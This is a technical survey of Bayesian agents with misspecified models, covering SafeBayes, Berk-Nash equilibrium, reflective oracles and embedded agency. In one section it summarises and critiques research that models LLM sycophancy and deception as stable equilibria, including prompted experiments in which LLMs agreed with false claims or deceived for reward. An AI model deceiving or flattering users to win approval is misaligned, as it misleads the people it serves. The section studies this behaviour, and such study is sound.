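Setting the learning rate η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 stops the agent from learning. In the example with heads rates of 0.5 and 0.9, setting η to ½ would reduce the odds after 100 tosses from 1,260:1 to about 35:1.

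Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it adds up the log loss the agent would expect at each step from forecasting with one member drawn at random according to the current weights. It picks the value with the lowest total. This penalizes weights spread over members that predict well together but badly on their own. Choosing η by the mixture's log loss fails because that loss is low even when the squared error is high.

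In the regression experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points to reach a given accuracy as it did when the model was correct. That is about the best one could hope for, since half of the points carried almost no information. The convergence theorem for SafeBayes requires bounded likelihood ratios and uses weights averaged over time.

A lower learning rate helps an agent find the best member, but it doesn't add the truth to the class. In the coin example, the forecast would still go to 0.5, only more slowly. Jewson also notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the stated uncertainty for every parameter. Another approach he reviews replaces the logarithmic loss with a different one, which can change which member is best. If the loss were the number of wrong guesses, for example, "always heads" would beat "fair coin" on the coin that lands heads 99% of the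 time. The designer must then choose the scale of the loss, which determines how quickly the agent becomes confident.

### Matching the best member of a large class

For a countable class, the surviving bound implies that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any member ρ by at most ln(1/w(ρ)), so the average excess per step goes to zero. This argument can fail for the uncountable classes statisticians often use, such as all heads rates between 0 and 1, because a single member can have weight zero.

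Ryabko's 2010 paper compares three goals for a predictor given such a class: to predict every process in the class, to predict every process that at least one member predicts, or to predict any process at all as well as the best member does. Suppose success means that the total variation distance over the entire future goes to zero or, for the third goal, is as small as the best member's. Then a predictor that achieves one of these goals achieves all three. Blackwell and Dubins's merging result can therefore still hold under misspecification if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to some member that the mixture dominates.

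No predictor meets this demanding standard for every possible heads rate. When we measure success by average KL divergence per step, each goal is strictly harder than the one before. For processes with finite memory, some predictor always matches the best member. For the class of all stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time, some predictor succeeds whenever the truth is in the class, but none always matches the best member when the truth is outside it.

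Bayesian mixtures can also be the wrong choice when the truth is outside the class. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, reports that for some uncountable classes, a predictor exists that matches the best member on any data, while every Bayesian mixture over the class does worse by a constant amount per step. When the truth is in the class, some mixture of countably many members always achieves the best possible worst-case average loss. He therefore recommends a class large enough to include the truth, even if this increases the worst-case loss. This is good advice for a forecaster, but a larger class gives an asymptotically optimal agent more apparent traps to test.

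### Can the agent notice?

A Bayesian agent cannot conclude from its own updates that its class M excludes the truth. The weights of the members of M sum to 1 before the first observation and after every update, so the agent is always certain that the truth is in M. Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian gives probability 0 to the data sequences on which it would fail to find the truth. Shalizi does not find this very reassuring, because the true process usually has prior probability 0 as well.

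Someone who compares the data with the agent's forecasts can still detect the misspecification. Suppose the coin with a true rate of 0.7 lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. The agent is almost certain that the rate is 0.5, which predicts 500 heads with a standard deviation of about 16, so the result is more than 12 standard deviations away. The other rate in the class, 0.9, fits even worse. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two likelihoods, so the agent's posterior does not show that both are tiny.

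In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued that statisticians should test a fitted model against the data and revise it when it fails, even though this step lies outside Bayesian updating. Infra-Bayesianism, which represents beliefs by sets of distributions, is a more radical response to the same certainty.

A check detects only the kind of misfit it measures. In the coin example, counting heads exposes the error, but comparing the agent's log loss with what it expects does not, because a forecast of 0.5 gives a log loss of ln 2 per toss whether the coin lands heads or tails. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest that SafeBayes can serve loosely as a check, because it selects a learning rate well below 1 only when the weights fail to concentrate. In the coin example the weights do concentrate, on the wrong rate of heads, so SafeBayes would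 tend to leave the learning rate at 1.

Checks also cover only the data the agent collects, which is a more serious problem when its actions determine what it observes. The agent that stopped trying the second button forecast its rewards perfectly, so it would pass any check of those forecasts.

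## What happens when a mistaken agent's own actions produce its evidence?

In the previous examples, the agent's beliefs had no effect on how the coins landed. But when an agent acts on its surroundings, its actions partly determine what data it sees. The data determine which of its wrong hypotheses fits best, and that hypothesis determines its next actions. This loop can leave the agent stuck on a bad action or switching between actions forever, and sometimes the agent's starting belief determines which action it settles on.

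Economists developed most of the theory of this loop. Their standard setting is much simpler than AIXI's. The agent faces the same decision in every period, and the outcome probabilities depend only on its current action, so there are no traps.

### Equilibrium under a wrong model

Let Q(y | a) be the true probability of outcome y after action a, and let Qθ(y | a) be the probability under hypothesis θ, one of the members of the agent's environment class. Suppose the agent takes each action a in a share π(a) of all periods. If these shares settle down, an extension of Berk's theorem shows that belief concentrates on the best-fit set:

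Θ*(π) = the hypotheses θ that minimize Σ π(a) × KL(Q(· | a), Qθ(· | a)), summed over all actions a

A hypothesis's errors about an action count in proportion to how often the agent takes that action, so errors about actions it never takes don't count.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use this set to define a resting point of the loop. The shares π form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some single belief meets two conditions:

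- It gives all its weight to hypotheses in Θ*(π).
- Every action that π uses has the highest expected immediate payoff under that belief.

A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the agent's beliefs are entirely correct. It is a self-confirming equilibrium if those beliefs are correct about the actions the agent takes but possibly wrong about the actions it doesn't take, as with the agent stuck on the safe button. Berk-Nash equilibrium also allows wrong forecasts about the actions the agent takes, as long as no other model in the agent's class fits better.

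### A stable wrong action

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of an overconfident worker. Her average output is (ability + a) × θ, where a is her effort and θ is the return to effort, which she has to learn. Suppose her ability and θ are both 1, but she is certain that her ability is 2. If effort lowers her payoff by a²/2, her best choice is a = θ = 1.

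Suppose she starts with the correct θ and the best effort. She expects an output of 3 and gets 2 on average. She can't conclude that she is less able than she thought, so she concludes that θ is 2/3 and cuts her effort to 2/3. Output falls again, to about 1.67 when she expected 1.78, and she lowers her estimate to 0.625. Her effort settles at about 0.618, where she expects an output of 1.618 and gets exactly that on average. Her payoff is then about 1.43, compared with 1.5 at the best effort.

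Learning has made this worker worse off, and comparing her forecasts with her output would no longer reveal any error. But her loss depends smoothly on the size of her mistake. If she believed her ability was 1.1, she would settle at an effort of 0.951 and lose almost nothing.

### Which actions can persist?

Behavior may never settle into an equilibrium, so Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, define a larger set of actions by elimination. The procedure starts with all actions. Each round keeps an action only if it is optimal under some belief on Θ*(π), where π is some mix of the actions left from the previous round. The actions that survive every round are Berk-Nash rationalizable. They form the largest set in which evidence from actions in the set can justify each member.

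Suppose the worker can choose any effort between 0 and 1. Whatever mix of efforts she tries, her best-fitting θ lies between 1/2 and 2/3, so only efforts in that range survive the first round. Those efforts lead to estimates between 0.6 and 0.625, and the next round narrows the range to between 0.615 and 0.619. Only the equilibrium effort survives every round.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that, with probability 1, every action the agent takes infinitely often, or keeps coming arbitrarily close to, is rationalizable. If only one action is rationalizable, the agent's actions converge to it. The theorem assumes that the sets of actions and hypotheses are compact and that some continuity conditions hold. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs concentrate on the best-fit set for the actual frequencies of its past actions, and that its actions become optimal given its beliefs, which excludes an agent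 that keeps exploring at a fixed rate.

The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because a rationalizable action need not persist.

### Endless cycling

Nyarko showed in 1991 that a misspecified agent may never settle on one action. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo work through, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20, so it should always charge 2. The monopolist assumes that average sales are α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values are α = 42 and β = 4, both outside those ranges.

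The monopolist cannot settle on either price. If it always charges 2, the only line in its class that fits is 40 − 3 × price, which implies sales of 10 units and revenue of 100 at the high price, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line implies sales of at least 26.8 units and revenue of at least 53.6 at the low price, so it cuts the price again. According to Esponda and Pouzo, Nyarko also showed that a monopolist with a correct model would converge to the best price.

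The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is a mix in which the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36. The best-fitting line is then 40 − (10/3) × price, which gives an expected revenue of 66.7 at either price. The monopolist switches because its preferred price changes with its estimate of β, not because it deliberately randomizes. Periods at the high price raise that estimate, and periods at the low price lower it. In this mix, the switching costs the monopolist about 2% of its revenue.

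Esponda and Pouzo proved that behavior converges to the mixed equilibrium in a version with one unknown demand parameter and small random shocks to payoffs. More generally, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that the shares of actions can converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium while the actions themselves keep changing. This result assumes that any hypotheses tied for best fit predict the same outcomes for the actions the agent takes.

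### Dependence on the starting belief

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one pays out on 60% of pulls and the right one on 80%. The agent considers only two hypotheses. Under A, the rates are 70% for left and 40% for right. Under B, they are 30% for left and 60% for right. Pulling left produces evidence for A, under which left is the better lever, and pulling right produces evidence for B, under which right is better. Always pulling left and always pulling right are therefore both equilibria.

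An agent that starts with 90% of its weight on A, and always pulls the lever that looks better, won't try the right-hand lever until failures on the left-hand one outnumber payouts by three. The chance that this ever happens is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so the agent has about a 70% chance of never trying the right-hand lever, which is the better one. If it starts with 90% on B instead, the chance that it ever tries the left-hand lever is 1 in 4,096.

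Thompson sampling solved the exploration problem when the class contained the truth, but it doesn't remove this dependence on luck. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyzes a Thompson-sampling learner with two equilibria of this kind. The learner's own random draws help determine which one it reaches, and it has a definite probability of reaching each.

### When do agents reach these states, and when do they stay?

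In 2017, Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack found necessary and sufficient conditions for actions to converge when the agent considers only two hypotheses. According to Esponda and Pouzo's summary of this work, planning ahead can make behavior less stable. A forward-looking agent may always see some benefit in another experiment, and so keep changing its actions where a short-sighted agent would settle.

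Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, allow much more general priors, with finitely many actions and outcomes. They prove that, whatever its discount factor, an agent can settle only on a "uniform" Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the action is optimal for every forecast that ties for best fit. For the earlier agent that considers only heads rates of 0.2 and 0.8 for a fair coin, betting on heads is a Berk-Nash equilibrium because 0.8 is one of the two best fits. But the agent's belief keeps swinging back to 0.2, so it can't bet on heads forever. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the possible limits further for classes with a continuum of hypotheses.

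An equilibrium action is uniformly strict if it is the only optimal action under every belief on its best-fit set. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that such an action is stable, meaning that for any probability below 1, there is a range of starting beliefs from which the agent settles on the action with at least that probability. Near those beliefs, the agent expects the action to do clearly better than the alternatives, and taking it produces data that usually keep the beliefs there. Both levers in the example are uniformly strict, so the worse one is as stable in this sense as the better one.

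Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in some special cases, an agent has a positive chance of reaching a stable action from any starting belief. In one, the agent thinks its actions don't affect the outcomes, so a lucky run of outcomes can convince it of whatever belief supports the action. In another, it thinks each action's outcomes reveal nothing about the other actions, and it is patient enough. Outside such cases, even a unique, uniformly strict equilibrium can be impossible to reach from some starting beliefs.

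The slightly overconfident worker ended up only slightly wrong, but the presence of other learners can turn a small mistake into a large one. Esponda and Pouzo describe a 2023 model by Murooka and Yamamoto in which two players see a shared outcome but not each other's actions. Each player infers the other's action by assuming that the other shares its beliefs. Under some technical conditions, the probability that their beliefs stay near the truth is zero, however small the misspecification.

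### Sycophancy as an equilibrium

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to large language models (LLMs). They argue that sycophancy, hallucination and deception are rational responses to a wrong model of the world rather than temporary training errors.

In their model of sycophancy, an AI system either agrees with a mistaken user or honestly corrects the user. A human rater, or a program trained to imitate one, approves of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The system wants only approval. Under hypothesis θ, agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ. The class therefore has no hypothesis on which both responses usually win approval, or on which both usually fail. The best fit is

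θ* = (share of agreement) × p_S + (share of honesty) × (1 − p_H)

and the system agrees when θ* is above ½. There are four main cases:

- If p_H is above ½ and p_S is below it, only honesty is rationalizable.
- If p_S is above ½ and p_H is below it, only sycophancy is.
- If both are above ½, each response sustains itself.
- If both are below ½, neither does, and the system keeps switching.

Suppose honesty wins approval 90% of the time and agreement 60%. A system that always agrees learns θ* = 0.6 and concludes that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time. If its designers forced it to be honest 10% of the time, θ* would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and it would still prefer to agree. It would prefer honesty only if honesty made up more than 20% of its record.

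Xu and colleagues compare this system with one that already knows both approval rates and is honest whenever p_H exceeds p_S. The comparison exaggerates the effect of misspecification, because a system that estimated the two rates separately could also get stuck on agreement if it began with a low estimate for honesty and never tested it. Occasional forced honesty would correct that system but not the misspecified one.

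The threshold of ½ also follows from the system's assumption that the two rates sum to 1. If the system assumed they summed to 1.2, each response would need an approval rate above 0.6 to sustain itself. We therefore shouldn't read "more than half the time" as a target for training real systems.

Xu and colleagues say that no equilibrium exists when both rates are below ½, but their definition counts only single actions, while the original definition also allows mixes of actions. With p_S = 0.2 and p_H = 0.4, θ* is exactly ½ when the agent agrees 25% of the time. Agreement looks better if the agent agrees less often than that, and honesty looks better if it agrees more often. A Bayesian with a full memory therefore keeps switching between the two and tends toward 25% sycophancy.

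Their model of hallucination has the same mathematics, with fluent falsehood in place of agreement. Their model of deception is different. The reward is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for getting caught, so deception has the higher expected reward only if the risk of detection is below 0.45. The true risk is higher, but the agent considers only risks within some interval. If the whole interval lies below 0.45, the agent deceives forever, and if the whole interval lies above 0.45, the agent is always honest.

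If the interval includes 0.45, both actions are rationalizable, which Xu and colleagues call "brittle alignment". Here the rationalizable set overstates the long-run danger. A Bayesian whose prior covers the interval would learn from repeated deception that the risk was above 0.45 and stop, so with probability 1 it deceives only finitely many times.

### What the experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested these models on six LLMs from four developers: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They put the last 10 choices and rewards into each prompt, without retraining the LLMs, and treated the LLM's response to this record as a Bayesian update. The experiments totaled more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions.

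In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the LLM chose whether to agree or correct it. The prompt told the LLM to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" and to learn from the record what earned rewards. The researchers tested a 10 × 10 grid of the reward rates p_S and p_H, with 10 runs of 50 steps for each pair, and measured behavior over the last fifth of each run. The median rate of sycophancy was near zero when only honesty was usually rewarded, and sycophancy was almost total when only agreement was. Results varied widely when both reward rates were high, and the LLMs switched between agreeing and correcting most often when both were low.

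The theory predicts this pattern, but an agent with no beliefs would produce much the same one if it repeated an action after a reward and switched after a failure. If honesty earns a reward 90% of the time and agreement 10%, this agent agrees on 10% of steps. If the rates are reversed, it agrees on 90%. If both rates are 90%, it switches about once in 10 steps, so over the 10 measured steps, some runs would be almost entirely honest and others almost entirely sycophantic. If both are 10%, it switches on 90% of steps.

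Exact frequencies could help distinguish the two explanations. With p_S = 0.2 and p_H = 0.4, the rule produces agreement 43% of the time, compared with 25% for the misspecified Bayesian. Xu and colleagues also cite theoretical work that treats learning from a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference. Even if that work is right, it doesn't show that an LLM's hypotheses put honesty and agreement on a single scale.

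The deception experiment used the payoffs above, 11 detection risks from 0 to 1, and three prompts. LLMs given the "overconfident" prompt almost always deceived, even when detection was nearly certain, while those given the "pessimistic" prompt almost never did, even at zero risk. The "conflicted" prompt told LLMs to keep their estimate between 0.10 and 0.60. They deceived less as the risk rose, but often continued when it was above 0.45.

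The prompts explain most of this. The overconfident prompt put the risk below 10% and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt put it above 90% and said that safety was the LLM's highest priority. The results show that LLMs follow such instructions for 50 steps, which is weak evidence about the limits of their own beliefs. A Bayesian with a full memory would not keep deceiving under the conflicted prompt. The LLM may do so because its record covers only 10 steps, so after 10 honest steps it no longer contains any failed deceptions.

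### Is safety a discrete phase?

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety is "a discrete phase" that depends on an agent's priors rather than on the size of its rewards. Neither claim follows from their models. The change is abrupt because the agent chooses the better of two actions, so even a perfectly informed agent switches abruptly when p_H overtakes p_S. The misspecified worker's effort, however, changes smoothly with the size of her mistake.

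The size of the rewards matters too. In the deception model, the critical risk is

(payoff of success − payoff of honesty) / (payoff of success − payoff of getting caught)

Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lowers the detection risk above which the agent prefers honesty from 0.45 to about 0.08. An overconfident agent that considers only risks up to 10% would then conclude from its failures that the risk is 10%. It would expect −10 from deceiving and 10 from honesty, so it would stop deceiving. Xu and colleagues are right that increasing the true chance of detection can't stop it while the penalty stays at 100, because the agent can't believe in a risk above 10%.

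They propose calling a system safe if none of its rationalizable actions is unsafe. Under the conditions of Esponda and Pouzo's theorem, no unsafe action would then persist, though the agent could still take unsafe actions while it learns. To check whether a system meets this definition, a designer would need to know the agent's class and the true process.

Xu and colleagues recommend designing agents that can't represent a low risk of detection. They suggest using a separate risk-assessment module with a minimum output, including more examples of failure and caution in the pre-training data, or removing particular circuits from the network. Their experiments used prompts and tested none of these methods. In their model, an agent that can't represent a low risk is honest whatever the true risk, but only while the payoffs stay the same. If the payoff for successful deception were 10,000 instead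 of 100, an agent that put the risk at 90% would deceive, because it would expect 910 from deception and 10 from honesty.

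## Can the environment class contain a world that contains the agent?

A designer could in principle repair each agent in the previous section by adding the missing hypothesis to its class. AIXI's class already contains every computable environment, but it generally omits worlds whose behavior depends on AIXI itself or on an equally powerful agent, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

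Ryabko points out that every predictor fails on some sequence. If the predictor is a program, a second program can run it and always print the symbol to which the predictor assigns lower probability, so the sequence it fails on is computable. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable, and AIXI has to find the best action under the forecasts of such a predictor. When two AIXIs interact, neither is guaranteed to have a hypothesis that matches the other.

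*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the wider problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his mind without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change and is smaller than it, so she can't store even one complete and accurate model of it. AIXI is like Alexei, but a robot would be like Emmy. Emmy's hypotheses don't include the true universe, which Demski and Garrabrant say "ruins a number of theoretical guarantees". They conclude that she needs reasoning that doesn't fit the standard Bayesian framework.

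AIXI has no model of agents as powerful as itself because it has more computational power than the environments in its class, whereas Emmy has too little memory to model her world. Most of the formal work is about AIXI's problem, and specifically about how agents with unlimited resources could represent one another.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

A direct way to put the agent into its own model is to have it predict its actions by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyze such a design, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and plans with the resulting percept forecasts.

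AIXI's environments take actions as given, so only percepts change their weights. Joint AIXI also gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its actions well, and it counts the action under consideration as evidence. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses give the action "left" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. When joint AIXI evaluates "left", it weights them 0.9 and 0.1. This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action partly by what taking it would indicate about the world.

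Joint AIXI is still misspecified, because it chooses actions to maximize reward rather than sampling them from any distribution in its mixture. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about those actions, so they studied the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. In their test environment, the agent's action is 0 or 1, and its reward equals its action. They show that, for some sequence of actions, the mixture never fully learns this rule. Its probability for the correct reward repeatedly falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, and its probability for the whole record of rewards goes to zero. By contrast, AIXI's ordinary mixture always gives that record at least the prior weight of the test environment.

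Normalizing the mixture repairs it for this case. Some of its programs stop producing output, so the mixture always assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Normalization removes this probability by dividing each symbol's probability by the total for all symbols. If the mixture assigns 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to an ending, the normalized probability of the correct reward is about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized mixture learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The original mixture's lasting error in the copying environment therefore comes from repeatedly assigning too much probability to the history being about to end, rather than to the wrong reward.

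The repaired guarantee is still weaker than AIXI's. It doesn't bound the total error, and it doesn't cover environments with randomness, such as a copying environment that flips one reward in ten at random. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to such environments, although the question is open.

Nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own actions would ever form a harmful sequence. No program can generate such a sequence, but joint AIXI isn't a program, so it still might. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time, and even the original mixture learns the resulting sequence. The failure would therefore require the agent to behave badly in a complicated way, which neither theorem proves or rules out.

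### The grain of truth problem

Agents can have correct hypotheses about other agents like themselves only if their hypothesis class contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that same class. Finding a large class with this property is the grain of truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer raised in 1993.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small class that contains a Bayesian player's own best policy. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every policy in the class cooperates until some chosen step or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One policy never defects first. Once anyone has defected, the best reply is to keep defecting. A Bayesian player therefore only has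 to decide when, if ever, to defect first, and the class contains a policy for every possible answer.

Adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. A patient player who suspects she faces tit-for-tat may want to cooperate after a round where both players defected, to restore cooperation. No policy in the enlarged class does this. If we add policies that do, the best replies to the new class may again lie outside it. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

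### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles let a program make use of predictions about programs as powerful as itself. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015. The programs in question can flip coins and consult the oracle. A query names a program T, an input x and a threshold p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle must obey these rules:

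- If the probability that T outputs 1 is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability that T outputs 0 is above 1 − p, it answers no.
- In all other cases, it may answer either way or randomize.

T may consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers must be consistent with their own effects. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, making the answer wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. Answering yes 60% of the time fails too, because the program would then output 1 with probability 0.4, for which the oracle must always answer no. The only consistent option is to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and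 in that case the rules allow the oracle to randomize.

The same resolution works at other thresholds. If the program's query uses a threshold of 0.3 instead of ½, the oracle has to answer yes 70% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy all such constraints.

A program can use the oracle to find another program's output probabilities by repeatedly halving an interval. Ten queries narrow a probability to a range of about 0.001. The oracle also gives every program a complete probability distribution, even if the program may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 arbitrarily between the two outputs, so the probability it assigns to 1 is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5.

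### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues define their environment class as all environments that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can generate, which includes every computable environment. They show that the class contains everything a Bayesian agent needs.

The first ingredient is the mixture, which a program can produce by obtaining the forecasts of all the other programs from the oracle and averaging them according to their weights. The mixture therefore belongs to the class of programs with oracle access that it averages over.

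Planning is harder because of ties. A program can calculate the values of two actions ever more precisely by looking further ahead, but if the values are exactly equal, it will never find out which one to choose. Leike and colleagues avoid this by constructing a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of first action − value of second action + 1) / 2

and asking the oracle whether this probability is above ½. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If they are worth the same, the probability is exactly ½. The oracle can then give any answer, and either action is optimal.

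A program with the oracle can therefore also implement the Bayes-optimal policy. If several such agents interact in a computable world, each agent's environment class contains its surroundings, including the other agents. Dominance then holds again, which restores both the logarithmic bound on prediction error and on-policy value convergence.

### From prediction to equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Kalai and Lehrer proved that when Bayesian players in a known, infinitely repeated game have beliefs that contain a grain of truth, their play eventually approximates a Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues assumed that this theorem applied to their agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) supply the missing proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct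 a policy class P and a mixture ζ that belongs to P and dominates every policy in it. They also correct the earlier claim that players need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian never needs to randomize to maximize expected reward. The randomness comes from the oracle, which a player lets choose when two actions are equally good.

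Foster and Young argued in 2001 that such learning is impossible if a small random real number is added to each payoff. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players don't randomize, and each could exploit an opponent it had learned to predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so can't include arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards. They add that the oracle can make the two actions' values exactly equal through how it handles programs that never finish. Their result thus depends on the oracle to coordinate the players' beliefs as well as to answer questions about them.

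Players who must also learn the rules of the game need more than a grain of truth to reach an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one matching-pennies player repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads. The player who wants a match wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by switching to a better policy, but each has a dogmatic prior under which deviating leads to ruin. They never reach an equilibrium, even though both players' classes contain the truth and both forecast their own rewards correctly.

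Thompson sampling solves this problem as it did for a single agent. If every player uses it over the reflective class, the probability that each player's policy is within any fixed margin of its best reply goes to 1. This holds in any computable game, and the players don't need to know at the start that they have opponents. They may still have false beliefs about moves nobody makes. Wyeth and colleagues also need prior weights that sum to 1 and that a program can estimate to any chosen precision, and AIXI's weights of 2^−K meet neither condition.

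These policies can also be limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the right answer. Leike and colleagues prove this by describing a search for the oracle. At stage k, the search assigns approximate answers to the first k queries and checks that they are consistent when each program runs for at most k steps. It then tries to extend and refine those answers, and backtracks if it can't. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search eventually stops revising it. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to games with more than two actions, and to players with different sets of actions.

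### Reflective universal inductors

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) revisits agents that predict their own actions and percepts together. Each hypothesis is a whole "universe" that includes the agent. Unlike joint AIXI's hypothesis class, these agents' class contains the universe they live in, so there is no need to treat their own actions as chosen by an adversary.

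Meulemans and colleagues obtain one such class from reflective oracles and another from a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor's oracle answers questions only about a single mixture ρ, which averages over programs that can consult this same oracle. One such question is whether ρ assigns a probability above 0.7 to the next bit being 1. As before, the oracle may randomize when the probability exactly equals the threshold, and they prove that such a consistent oracle exists.

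With access to this oracle, the program that always prints the symbol its predictor considers less likely belongs to the class that ρ covers, so ρ's forecasts must converge to the program's true behavior. But whenever ρ gives 1 a probability other than exactly ½, the program prints the less likely symbol, and the forecast is off by more than ½. The forecasts can therefore converge only if they are exactly ½ from some point on. The oracle's answers then approach fair coin flips, and so does the program's output. The program could defeat any ordinary predictor, but ρ predicts this random output as well as any predictor could.

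Meulemans and colleagues prefer this device in one respect, because programs that never finish add nothing arbitrary to the mixture. In exchange, all agents must share the same prior, while agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors. For each bit of output, a program must also set a limit on its oracle queries before making any. Exact planning over an infinite future may need infinitely many queries, so the agents plan a finite number of steps ahead with a small error, and gradually extend the horizon and reduce the error.

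Such agents converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly correct about what actually happens. This state needn't be a Nash equilibrium. Like joint AIXI, the agents treat their own choices as evidence, so two copies of the same agent may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because each expects the other to make the same choice.

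### Shared oracles and bounded agents

All these constructions restore realizability only for agents that share an oracle. The class for one agent's reflective oracle needn't contain a second agent that uses a different one. Given an infinite list of programs that never produce output, a reflective oracle can assign them any outputs, so an agent that acts on those assignments can follow any sequence of actions. For some choice of the second oracle, the second agent always takes the action that the first agent's predictor considers least likely. Wyeth and colleagues themselves find it hard to see how one could justify assuming that all players share an oracle. They consider the assumption more reasonable when one agent models itself and its environment, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture.

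The agents also require unlimited computation, so they have no need for a faster processor. Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they regard this requirement as its one serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement.

Agents with equal, limited computation can't rely on simulating each other. A program that can run for 1,000 steps can simulate an opponent that runs for 100, but the opponent can't simulate it in return. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that reflective oracles are one possible model of how humans stop reasoning about each other's reasoning. But real agents might stop in many other ways, such as guessing or using a crude model of the other agent, and the theorems don't show that their beliefs would then be consistent.

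The constructions also don't help Emmy with her lack of memory. An agent with a trillion bits of memory can't store the exact state of a world that takes ten trillion bits to describe, whether or not that world contains other agents. If the agent uses a class of simplified models instead, the true world is outside that class, and the agent's prediction error depends on how well the best simplified model predicts.

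Limit-computability doesn't close this gap. A machine that runs the reflective-oracle search for a fixed time is an ordinary program, so a computable world containing it is already in AIXI's original class. But the machine can't carry out AIXI's inference over that class. Its approximate oracle may give wrong answers, and the convergence theorem provides no way to tell how many are wrong or when the search will correct them.

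## What if the agent's model of its own policy is wrong?

An agent that plans by predicting its own later actions can choose badly even when its model of the world is exactly right. If it wrongly expects to abandon a task halfway, it may never start, and so never learn that it would have finished.

AIXI avoids this problem because it works out its future actions by exhaustive search instead of predicting them, and it repeats the search at every step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI to replace most of this search with learning. Game-playing programs such as MuZero use a similar idea, training a network to predict the moves that the program's own search will choose.

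### How Self-AIXI chooses an action

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over the policies in a class P:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) × π(a | h), summed over every π in P

Here ω(π | h) is the current weight of policy π. The agent updates this weight by Bayes' rule after each action, so it treats its own past actions as evidence about how it will act in future.

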